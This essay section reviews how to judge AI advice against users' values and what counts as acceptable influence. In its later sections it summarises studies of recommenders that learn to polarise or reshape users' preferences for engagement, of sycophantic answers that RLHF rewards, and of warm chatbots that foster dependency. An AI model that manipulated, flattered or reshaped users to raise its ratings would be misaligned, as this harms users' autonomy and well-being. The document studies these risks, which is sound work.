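Suppose a developer asks Tom what he values, and he says "a healthy life". He might mean more energy, a lower risk of heart disease or fewer rows at home, and these could call for different advice. His values may also conflict, for example if he cares about both his band and his mother's wish that he keep up his chemistry. He may weigh them differently depending on the context, putting music first during term and his mother's wish first when he is choosing a university.

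Asking more questions helps, but the developer has to decide which ones. Edelman and colleagues point out that finding out whether a person values integrity requires asking about particular conflicts, such as whether to tell the truth when lying would be kinder. Choosing those conflicts already requires a view of what integrity is.

People also often work out what they value while somebody is asking. If an interviewing model suggests that Tom cares about creativity and he agrees, the transcript can't show whether he already held that value or just accepted a plausible suggestion. This is a concern because most participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment defended an answer they had rejected. A developer could estimate the interviewer's influence by randomising how the interview begins. If 70% of students name mastery as their main aim after hearing an example about curiosity, and only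 40% do so after one about a balanced life, the choice of example accounts for the 30-percentage-point difference. The answers can still be useful, because people can learn something true about themselves from a conversation, but the model will have influenced the standard by which the developer judges it.

Even with a reliable list of someone's values, the developer has to judge whether a recommendation expresses them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, studied how far people agree on such judgements. After training and a short test, 1,079 people in the United States each rated 30 posts from X, out of a set of 5,211. The ratings covered 19 values, such as achievement, caring and tradition, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and his colleagues had identified in studies across several countries. The scale ran from 0, meaning that the post didn't express the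 value, to 6.

For each post, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between people's ratings, which measures how similarly they ordered the 19 values.

| Each person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
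| A model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

People disagreed most about humility, caring and dependability. They disagreed least about personal security, dominance and resources, perhaps partly because few posts seemed to express these. For eight of the values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. An evaluator who cares about achievement may therefore see it in advice where another evaluator does not.

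These correlations make the disagreement look worse than it is. If two people each see one value in a post but pick different ones, they agree that 17 of the 19 values are absent, yet the correlation between their ratings is slightly negative. Two people who both see no values agree completely, but the method has to leave out their ratings. Epstein and colleagues therefore advise using the numbers to compare methods, not as absolute measures of quality.

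With only 25 calibration ratings from each person, the personalised model matched that person's readings better than other people did. However, it predicted which values a person would see in a post, not which values they hold or whether a piece of advice would serve them. Social media posts are also shorter and often more ambiguous than a study plan. The results are still fairly strong evidence against using one unadjusted language model to judge whether advice reflects "caring".

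### A test that measured preference again

An earlier study shows how easily a developer who sets out to test value alignment can end up measuring satisfaction instead. Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024) asked in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* whether an assistant aligned with its user's values is a good assistant, and answered "Certainly". Their evaluators completed a 120-question personality questionnaire. The team treated the answers as the evaluators' values and adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3-70B to match them. It also built a misaligned version by reversing the answers.

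Evaluators then compared responses to 300 general prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the aligned version to the original model 38% of the time and called it a tie 31% of the time, which leaves 31% for the original. The aligned version did significantly better than the misaligned one. Its lead over the original was small, and chance could easily produce it if the figures come from one judgement per prompt.

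The questionnaire measures traits such as extraversion and neuroticism, not values. An anxious person needn't value anxiety, and she may want a calmer adviser. The larger problem is that the evaluators showed only which answers they preferred. If Maya preferred a flattering answer that steered her away from mastering chemistry, the test would count it as aligned with her values. The test can't detect a conflict between what she values and what she likes, because it uses her preferences to measure both.

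Zhu and colleagues wanted to learn whether alignment increases satisfaction, so it made sense to ask about preferences. The reasoning becomes circular when someone uses the result as evidence that the advice serves users' values. To test that, Maya could describe her aims in September, before the model advises her. In May, reviewers who didn't know which model had written which plan could judge how well each plan fitted her description, and after the exam she could say whether she still endorsed those aims. These checks all rely on human judgement, but not all of them rely on her reaction to the answer. The reviewers may disagree with each other, as Epstein's raters did. Maya may also have changed her mind for good reasons since September, and judging that requires a separate standard for legitimate change.

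### Better off, as judged by themselves

The oldest objection to advising people according to their "real" values is that it is paternalistic. If Tom asks for a rereading plan and the model gives him self-testing on the grounds that he would want it if he thought more clearly, somebody else's opinion has replaced his. The developer, who profits from the product, may also find it convenient to believe that users value whatever keeps them subscribed.

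Economists and lawyers have argued about the same problem in connection with nudges, which change how a choice is presented, for example by setting a different default, but leave every option open. In their book *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say that the aim is to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, the economist Robert Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of that phrase. On one reading, a person's judgement is the one she would make with full information, attention and self-control. This reading covers a great many nudges but allows paternalism, because the planner decides what counts as a lapse. On the other, the person already wants to make the choice but has trouble doing so. This reading respects her judgement but applies to far fewer cases.

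*Better Off, as Judged by Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) responds by separating three kinds of case. In the first, people know what they want and a nudge helps them get it, as when a shopping assistant finds the cheapest 8K television. In the second, people have a problem with self-control. Maya may want to test herself every evening but fail to start, and a reminder helps her do what she has already chosen. The reminder is easiest to defend if she asked for it, for instance by turning on a mode that holds her to her own goals. In the third kind, people would be content with either outcome, or the nudge itself creates the preference by which they judge it.

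*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She prefers it and doesn't want to switch. In a parallel world, the default is an expensive plan with better cover, and she prefers that one. In both worlds, Mary would say yes if asked whether she is "better off". Sunstein accepts that the phrase is ambiguous. He treats welfare as the goal and people's own judgements as a good but imperfect test of it.

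Sugden (2017) stands by his criticism in a further reply. If Mary's preference depends on the default, the employer can't use it to choose the default, whether the employer asks her before or after. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), a blog's outline of the exchange, also reports his point that treating welfare as the goal and preferences as a doubtful measure of it leaves room for the planner's own interests.

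Sugden seems right about Mary, and her situation is probably common among people who ask for advice. Tom might be happy aiming for a pass if the model mentions the checklist first, and happy aiming higher if it starts with self-testing. His later approval would then support whichever recommendation he got. But it doesn't follow that the model should simply do what he asks. It has to put something first, and when it has no good evidence about which aim he would endorse, it can at least tell him that the choice depends on his aim and explain the drawbacks of each method. A chatbot can ask each user what they want, unlike an employer setting a default for thousands of staff.

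Respecting Tom's judgement allows telling him how many exam points each method adds, even if he didn't ask, but rules out hiding the checklist from him on the grounds that education is good for him.

### When the advice affects other people

Thaler and Sunstein's criterion suits choices that affect only the person making them. Sunstein treats nudges that prevent harm to others, such as pollution, separately. Much of the advice people ask a chatbot for affects others too. A code design affects the colleagues who will maintain it, and advice on leaving a partner affects the partner. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user's preferences and well-being or other people's as well.

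One answer is to add everybody up. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, supports this. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the AI system's do too, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. If people also share the same beliefs about the facts, the system must maximise

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

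where Uᵢ is one person's utility and wᵢ is the fixed weight that person gets. The theorem doesn't provide the weights. Suppose that Maya asks how to get a good mark in a group project with little effort, and the model suggests leaving the write-up to the other three students. She gains 3 units and they lose 2 each, so with equal weights the total falls by 3. The advice comes out as good only if Maya counts for more than twice as much as each of the others.

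Equal weights would stop this advice but also demand a lot of the user. If doing the whole write-up left Maya 5 units worse off and each of the others 2 units better off, a model using equal weights would tell her to do it all. Few people would want an adviser like that. A more plausible arrangement would let the model favour the user within limits. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm somebody else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the people affected should sometimes have a veto, as copyright holders might over stories that copy their work, even if most users would enjoy the stories.

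Limits of this kind usually depend on social norms. For example, leaving the write-up to others wrongs them if the group agreed to share it. But the norm could be unfair, such as when everyone expects the girls to do the writing. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that norms and group preferences can encode exclusion or harm, so developers should distinguish describing a norm from endorsing it. It also notes that defining terms such as "values" and "norms" more precisely won't settle whose values should govern a system.

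The user's own values can't settle these limits either. A considerate user may care about her classmates, but if a user doesn't, her values give the model no reason to protect them. The limits therefore have to come from the law, public agreement or the developer, who should then publish them so that people can object.

User feedback won't enforce those limits, because the other person in a quarrel can't rate the advice. A developer who wants to protect that person has to measure the effect on them separately, for example by asking reviewers to read the same advice from that person's side.

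## Judging a recommendation that changes the user's preferences

Suppose that in September Maya wants to master chemistry, and her revision model could coach her for the year in either of two ways. It could help her study towards the aims she already has, and she would rate that coaching 6 out of 10 in both September and May. Or it could recommend the easiest route to a pass every week, and praise her for being realistic, until she stops caring whether she understands chemistry. This second kind of coaching deserves a 2 by her September standards but a 9 by her May standards, because by then she wants an easy pass and is getting one.

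A developer who collects Maya's ratings in May will choose the coaching that changed her, by 9 to 6, but one who judges by what she wanted in September will choose the other, by 6 to 2. Waiting for hindsight helped when a customer found out that her television lacked 8K resolution, but it doesn't help here because Maya already knows what happened and likes it.

Adoption and value alignment become ambiguous too. Maya keeps to the easy routine all year and would choose it again, so she has reached the last stage of adoption. The developer can count her as an adopter but doesn't know whether to call her a success. Value alignment depends on what she considers important on reflection, but she would reach different answers in September and in May. The model has changed the standard that the developer was going to judge it by, and a coherent target is supposed to prevent that.

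Experiments suggest that language models can change users' preferences. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that using a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting shifts in moral judgement.

### A model of a changing judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual description of a reinforcement-learning task. In it, the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores the step.

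To this they add θ, which stands for everything about the person that affects how she scores a step, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the model needs the probability

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

of each next state and next θ, given the current ones and the action. Every θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any step, including steps that happen while the person has a different θ. Maya in September can have a view about how the model should treat her in May.

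In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his ordinary views.

| Who gives the score | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his ordinary views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Ordinary Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he later comes to want it, while Bob the conspiracy theorist wants the system always to show it. No policy is best by both sets of scores, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous.

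Carroll and colleagues argue that treating θ as part of the state, and writing a single reward function that depends on it, does not remove the ambiguity. The engineer still has to decide which θ to use to score each step. Using the θ the person has at the time is one possible choice, but the notation makes it easy to overlook that it is a choice.

Some changes in θ are less troubling than others. If Maya turns down breakfast because she has just eaten, her tastes haven't really changed. If she gives up on chemistry because the model told her, falsely, that universities look only for a pass, a developer can judge the advice by what she would want if her beliefs were correct. Current methods of learning rewards from feedback don't separate beliefs and moods from preferences, but it is clear what separating them would achieve. The advice is hard to judge when Maya has all her facts right in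 both September and May but wants different things.

### Whose standards should count

To compare the possible standards, suppose Maya's coaching lasts ten weeks, she scores each week, and the second kind of coaching changes her tastes completely after the first week.

| Whose standards score each week | Coaching that leaves her tastes alone | Coaching that changes them |
|---|---|---|
| Maya at the start | 60 | 20 |
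| Maya at the end | 60 | 90 |
| Maya in that week | 60 | 83 |
| Maya as she would have been without the model, if her tastes would have stayed the same | 60 | 20 |

If everything is judged by the user's preferences at the end, the system can influence Bob in any way it likes as long as he approves afterwards. The standard is still attractive because people usually understand their choices better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF comes close to this standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

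It seems fairer to judge each moment by the preferences the user has at the time, because that is the self who lives through it. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to raise total engagement do roughly this. In Bob's case, such a system would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because the many later scores of 100 outweigh the single score of −100 within three steps.

Influence can even increase the sum when the person opposes it in every state of mind. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, someone in an ordinary state gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Influence puts them in a second state, in which they give 25 points to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. In both states, they prefer to be left alone. But over three steps, leaving them alone gives a total of 15 points, while influencing them twice and then leaving them alone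 gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The second total is higher because the person rates both options higher in the second state. Treating ratings from the two states as comparable raises the same difficulty as adding Anna's ratings to Ben's, although here both sets of ratings come from one person.

Judging recommendations by the user's initial preferences would protect Maya, but it would also hold people to whatever they wanted when the system learned their preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the policy that scores best by this standard keeps him one, and if he changes his mind by chance, the policy changes it back. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences could keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the client was about to question.

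This standard also doesn't remove the incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

The last standard in the table lets people change, but only as they would have changed without the system. It would protect Maya unless she was going to lose interest anyway. But a tutor or therapist is valuable partly because people develop differently with one than without one, and this standard doesn't count that as a benefit. It also doesn't help the poet, whose ambition was there before any system encouraged it. Applying the standard also requires deciding what "without the system" means, since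 Maya's alternative might be a teacher, a search engine or another company's chatbot. Withholding the model from a random group, as is done to measure uplift, would show only how students like her change on average.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. One forbids any influence on how preferences develop, and in most of their examples the only policy it allows is inaction. Another, their own proposal, permits a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as having no system. It then rules out any permitted policy if another permitted policy is better for some self and worse for none. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would each prefer their own career, but both think either career is better than staying undecided, so the system may encourage one.

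This unanimity rule would stop Bob's system and also reject the coaching that changes Maya, if her September self would rather have no model than a 2. But it gives a veto to every possible self, including those that nobody would trust. If one version of Maya could come to resent all schooling, the rule might forbid the model to teach her anything. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical, so a developer has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

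### How a system learns to shift preferences

A system can change its users without being instructed to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making people easier to predict. The designer wanted the first but specified a score that rewards both.

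"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" defines an incentive for a behaviour as present if the behaviour would raise the score, and as hidden if the learning algorithm would not find it even with plenty of training. Changing the algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even if the target stays the same. The paper tests for this with a game in which cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A learner that never cooperates averages −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. But a learner trained to maximise only the current round's score should never cooperate, because it would count the immediate loss and ignore the later gain.

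Plain learning algorithms behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then trained several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, a method called population-based training. With large populations, cooperation often spread. Each learner still ignored the future, but those that had cooperated earlier now received the benefits, so they scored well and the selection step copied them.

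This matters for chatbots because companies also select among versions. A company that releases the version whose users are happiest after three months can choose one that makes users easier to please, even if every version was trained to optimise only one answer at a time. The game is far simpler than a chatbot, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see gradually leave. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed readers' interests more. Because the simulation was built so that articles change interests, the result shows only that population-based training increased the change. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefits from the effects of its own earlier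 actions, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well for the news service.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that plans ahead. They define user tampering as a recommender changing people's opinions to get more engagement later. They call tampering learnable when recommendations can affect opinions, opinions affect later clicks, and the effect can raise the reward. The recommender exploits tampering if it would have learned to recommend something else had recommendations not affected opinions.

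Their simulated recommender offered each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Based on research about social media, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more committed to their own.

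The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it first showed left-wing and centrist articles to identify their leaning. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which few of these users clicked. It spent the second half showing left-wing articles to these users, who had become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, what they already liked. The strategy also appeared with kinds of user that were absent from training.

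In the middle phase, the system gives up some clicks now to get more later. Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks. If it raised the chance of a click on each later left-wing article by 2 percentage points, it would make up that loss after 15 of them, so it would be worth doing early in the sequence but not late.

A simple alternative that chose at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source earned a similar total. The recommender still settled on polarising people each time the researchers retrained it, so a developer can't assume that tampering will appear only when it brings a large advantage. But the researchers wrote the rule that made tampering possible, and real people don't polarise so reliably. The simulation is good evidence of how such an algorithm behaves when it can change users' preferences, but it provides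 no evidence of how often it could change those of real people.

### Whether a short horizon removes the incentive

If long-term rewards encourage systems to change people, one possible remedy is to reward only the immediate response. This would work in Maya's case, provided that she scores each week by the standards she has at the time. Over n weeks, the coaching that changes her tastes earns 2 + 9(n − 1) points, and the coaching that doesn't earns 6n. After two weeks the totals are 11 and 12, so a system optimised over two weeks will leave her tastes alone. After three weeks they are 20 and 18, so a system optimised over three weeks will change them. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for settings where a person has two possible selves and the change can't be reversed. If the average score a system can eventually get after changing the person is higher than the best it can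 get without doing so, the change always increases the system's total score over a long enough horizon.

Other kinds of influence increase the system's reward immediately, and a short horizon makes these problems worse. Clickbait gets a click today but later reduces the reader's trust in the site, which only a system with a longer horizon would take into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A sycophantic answer also influences the user before they rate it, so ordinary RLHF can reward it even though the training considers only one answer at a time.

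It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. Suppose a video site recommends one video at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session. That prediction depends on what the site will recommend next. Each time the company retrains the predictor on data from the latest version of the site, it carries out one step of a standard reinforcement-learning procedure. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate predictions and a stable environment, the site would end up with the same policy as a system designed to plan the whole session. Real sites don't fully meet either condition, so it is unknown how close they come to that policy.

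This is a problem for the hindsight ratings that worked so well against the lying shop assistant. A developer who chooses each piece of advice by the rating it is predicted to get in May gives the model a horizon of eight months. Delaying the rating is harmless for a television, because a shop assistant has little chance to change what the customer wants from a screen before she unpacks it. Over a year of coaching, a later rating protects Maya better against false claims, but it also makes her less protected against a change in her aims.

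Krueger and colleagues note that even a system with no incentive to change people may change them by accident. They think this is often better than giving the system an incentive to keep preferences fixed, because people should be able to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

### Adaptive preferences and changing selves

Philosophers were asking whose preferences should count long before chatbots existed. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, without intending to change. Someone who can't afford to travel and sets out to enjoy her own city also ends up wanting what she can get, but she changed her preferences on purpose.

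Maya's loss of interest in chemistry resembles the fox's change more than the deliberate one, which is a reason to distrust her rating of 9. But the argument also applies to preferences people had before using the model, such as Tom's modest aims, so a developer can't assume that only a user's original preferences are authentic.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers experiences that change what a person values and that she can't properly imagine beforehand, such as having a first child. Someone deciding whether to become a parent can't rely on her present tastes, because parenthood will change them, or on her future tastes, because she doesn't yet know what having them is like. Paul concludes, in Carroll and colleagues' summary, that there is no rational basis for choices that change the self. If so, a chatbot that confidently tells someone to have a child because parents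 like her report high satisfaction is answering a different question from the one she faces, though it can still give her relevant facts, such as the cost of childcare.

Richard Pettigrew is more optimistic. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person should weigh the utilities of her past, present and future selves and maximise the average. With a weight of w on Maya's later self and 1 − w on her earlier one, the coaching that changes her is better if

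2(1 − w) + 9w > 6, which means w > 4/7

So she should accept it only if her later self counts for more than about 57%. This makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose the weight. Paul was not convinced by the proposal. Carroll and colleagues consider it a significant step forward but see difficulties in applying it to a series of decisions. If Maya gives her later self a weight of 50% in September and 60% in October, she will reject the coaching and then accept it, even though the coaching is the same. They also doubt that weights and utilities can be separated. When ordinary Bob gives −100 to being shown conspiracy theories, that number may already reflect his opinion of the happy conspiracy theorist he would become.

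Pettigrew's theory is for people making decisions about themselves, as Maya does when she sets the weight and so decides how much to trust the person she might become. If the developer sets it instead, a company with an interest in the answer decides how far its product may change her.

### Teaching also changes preferences

Now suppose that Tom's revision model can either help him pass with a checklist or set him puzzles and experiments until he comes to love chemistry. He would rate the checklist 6 in both September and May. The puzzles deserve a 2 by his standards in September, because they take up evenings he could spend with his band, but a 9 by his standards in May.

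Tom's numbers are the same as Maya's, yet many people would say that he had a good teacher and that something went wrong in Maya's case. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. Her scores and the effects of each action are the same as Bob's, so anyone who judges only by the scores and probabilities can't approve of Diana's trainer while condemning Bob's recommender.

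Carroll and colleagues accept the objection that the description must have left something out, namely how the change happened and what it was a change to. But they doubt that anyone could collect all of that information for a system that talks to people about everything.

Limiting the amount of change doesn't distinguish the cases either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a rule called bounded influence, which compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline. If Dₜ is the distance between them at time t, the rule sets a budget B for the total and a maximum δ for each step:

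D₀ + D₁ + D₂ + … ≤ B, and every Dₜ ≤ δ

Such limits would slow Maya's decline and give her, her parents or her teacher more time to notice it, but they would slow Tom's progress just as much. They may suit a shopping assistant, which should not change anyone very much, but a tutor that always stayed within a small limit would be a poor one.

### Tests for acceptable influence

Consent is an appealing test because it leaves the decision to the person. If Tom says in September that he would like to find out whether chemistry can be interesting, a model that helps him find out is doing what he asked. Many people also object to influence they haven't asked for. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18% of survey respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias.

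But consent can be hard to interpret. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order a burger. She has withdrawn her consent to the refusal, and the assistant has to decide whether to follow her earlier request or her later one. If Paul is right, people also can't give fully informed consent to the changes that matter most. Consent isn't always necessary, since a friend who points out, unasked, that Maya's plan will lose her a university place has not wronged her. It also isn't always enough. If a user ticked a consent box when signing up, that wouldn't excuse an assistant that flattered them for a year.

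Another test is whether the influence works by giving people evidence and arguments they can examine and reject, as a teacher does, or by manipulating them through flattery, fear or repetition. Sharma and colleagues use a criterion of this kind in their definition of distorted value judgements, which includes cases where the model gives a confident moral verdict and the user adopts it without thinking critically.

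Developers can partly measure whether the quality of the case is what persuades students. They could have the model argue for self-testing with some students and for rereading with others, then compare how many in each group it persuades. If 60% take up self-testing and 20% take up rereading, the students are responding at least partly to the quality of the case. If the figures are 60% and 58%, the model can persuade students almost as easily of the worse method, so its success with self-testing isn't evidence that it taught them anything. The developers would have to tell the rereading group afterwards that self-testing works better.

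*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's agency, sets a strict rule about influence. It deducts three points from an answer that subtly steers the user away from a stated value, for example by offering unsolicited counterarguments. On a separate test, it deducts seven points if the answer ignores a factual error and ten if it repeats the error as fact. Under this scoring, a model should correct mistaken beliefs without being asked but leave the user's values alone.

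That division works when a student says that rereading is the most effective way to revise, which is false, or that she cares more about her band than about chemistry, which is up to her. It works less well when she says she values "learning properly" and therefore rereads everything twice. Telling her that she would learn more by testing herself corrects a belief, but it also argues against something she has called a value. If the penalty discourages the model from telling her this, she could miss a good argument. The penalty makes more sense for concealed pressure than for a counterargument that the model offers openly and she can dismiss.

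People also learn to value things through experience, not only through reasons. Tom comes to love chemistry by doing experiments and finding that he enjoys them, much as people come to like a kind of music by listening to it. A test that allowed only arguments would rule out this kind of influence. A better test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew how it worked. Tom would probably not mind learning that the model had chosen experiments to interest him. But if Maya learned that the model had praised her lack of ambition because contented students give higher ratings, the praise would, or at least should, lose its effect.

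The remaining test is whether the person endorses the change afterwards. Paul and Sunstein apply a version of it to nudges. Maya's 9 passes this test, but so would the approval of anyone a system had manipulated thoroughly enough. Pettigrew therefore requires people to agree, both before and after the nudge, that it is beneficial.

Pettigrew's stricter version rejects Maya's coaching. It seems to reject Tom's too, since he also gave it a 2 in September, but Pettigrew distinguishes what a person values at one time from her overall judgement, which can give weight to what she values at other times. Tom may expect to resent the lost evenings and still approve overall, because he thinks becoming someone who loves chemistry would be a good thing. Maya in September would probably have been appalled at the thought of no longer caring, so she would not have approved overall.

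To use this test, a developer would have to ask the user, before the coaching starts, about the possible change as well as the present preference, with a question such as "Would you be glad if you ended the year caring more about chemistry, or less?" Someone other than the model should ask, because *Deflecting the Value Compass* warns that a language model may shift the values it is supposed to record. The answer still can't settle every case. If Tom says in September that he would hate to become someone who spends his evenings on chemistry, and by May is delighted that he did, the change fails the test, even though many parents and teachers would have been proud to bring it about.

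## Effects on users over weeks and on which patterns spread

The figures for Maya and Tom are based on the assumption that a model can change what a student wants over a school year. Researchers have followed real users for much shorter periods. In three randomised trials, people talked to a chatbot repeatedly for five days to four weeks, while researchers tracked how much they liked it and whether they were better off. A model's recommendations also affect which patterns become common if millions of people ask it how to revise or how to structure a program.

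### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, a study for Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot affects people differently over time when it knows more about them. The 992 participants completed a long questionnaire about their lives, and the researchers then randomly assigned each of them to one of three chatbots. Participants had five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes with their chatbot about their relationships, on topics such as setting boundaries. One chatbot received a summary of the questionnaire, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the control chatbot started afresh each day.

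In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and useful. Ratings of closeness averaged about 4.2 and rose by 0.15 points a session, while ratings of competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14. Personalisation made no detectable difference to these increases, so Akbulut and colleagues attribute them mainly to repeated exposure.

The trial randomised personalisation but not exposure. Everyone had five sessions, so there was no comparison group to show how the answers would have changed with fewer. The topic also changed each day, and people may answer a question differently the fifth time they see it. Exposure is a plausible explanation for the change in answers, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that personalisation mattered little.

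Personalisation did affect how willing people were to take advice. After the first session, willingness was 0.39 points lower with the questionnaire-based chatbot than with the control, and 0.34 points lower with the one that remembered conversations. The second chatbot had no conversations to remember on the first day, so it differed from the control only in its instructions on how to personalise. Those instructions probably made people less willing to take its advice. By the fifth session, the gap for the questionnaire-based chatbot had roughly halved.

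After the last session, the researchers tested reliance by asking participants to list unusual uses for a paperclip. Participants could open a list of 20 AI suggestions, half of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing bread. Participants expected 10 cents for each plausible use and another $2 if all twenty of their answers were plausible. Neither personalised group copied detectably more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. The group whose chatbot remembered conversations copied about half a suggestion more from the plausible half of the list, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests.

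The task is a weak measure of reliance on personal advice. Participants knew they could copy suggestions without penalty, so someone who had given up on getting the $2 had little reason to check them. Also, some of the "impossible" uses are possible. For example, a magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle.

At the end of the week, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend (by 0.62 points) or an expert (by 0.66). Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advisers fell in the control group and in the group whose chatbot remembered conversations, but not in the questionnaire group. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that talking to one caused the fall. Comfort with asking experts was 0.30 points higher in the questionnaire group than in the control group, which is better evidence because people were assigned to the groups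 at random.

The trial didn't measure whether the advice improved anyone's relationships. The groups didn't detectably differ in participants' belief in their own ability to cope or in their regret about what they had shared. So although participants found the chatbot more useful, the trial doesn't show that it helped them more.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations like the one Yang and colleagues found for sycophancy. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal at −1 to very warm at +1, by adding or subtracting the vector at different strengths. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and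 experiences, and expressed interest in the user.

The 2,028 participants, who were representative of UK adults, each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether the conversations covered personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier ones. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

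On scales from 0 to 100, people found the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones and 5.4 points more likeable, averaged over the month. They did not find the warm versions more helpful; the difference was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 2.3.

The warm versions' advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, because people gradually tired of them and grew to like the cold ones more. A company that compared the versions after one conversation would have measured nearly three times the advantage that remained a month later.

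On measures of attachment, people who used the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness increased over the month with every version, slightly faster with the warm ones, even as people felt less understood. But most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study rather than steadily growing attachment.

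Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while becoming sadder about parting from it, which they treat as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. They identified the pattern from trends in a few of each participant's ratings, so it isn't a diagnosis.

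The warm versions slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation, but did not improve their emotional or social health over the month. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects of warmth over four weeks. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Memory had no detectable effect on liking or health.

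Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate strength of about 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. A developer who optimised for engagement would therefore stop short of maximum warmth, but would end up near the strength that produces the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a strength of about 0.28.

### Three weeks of agreement

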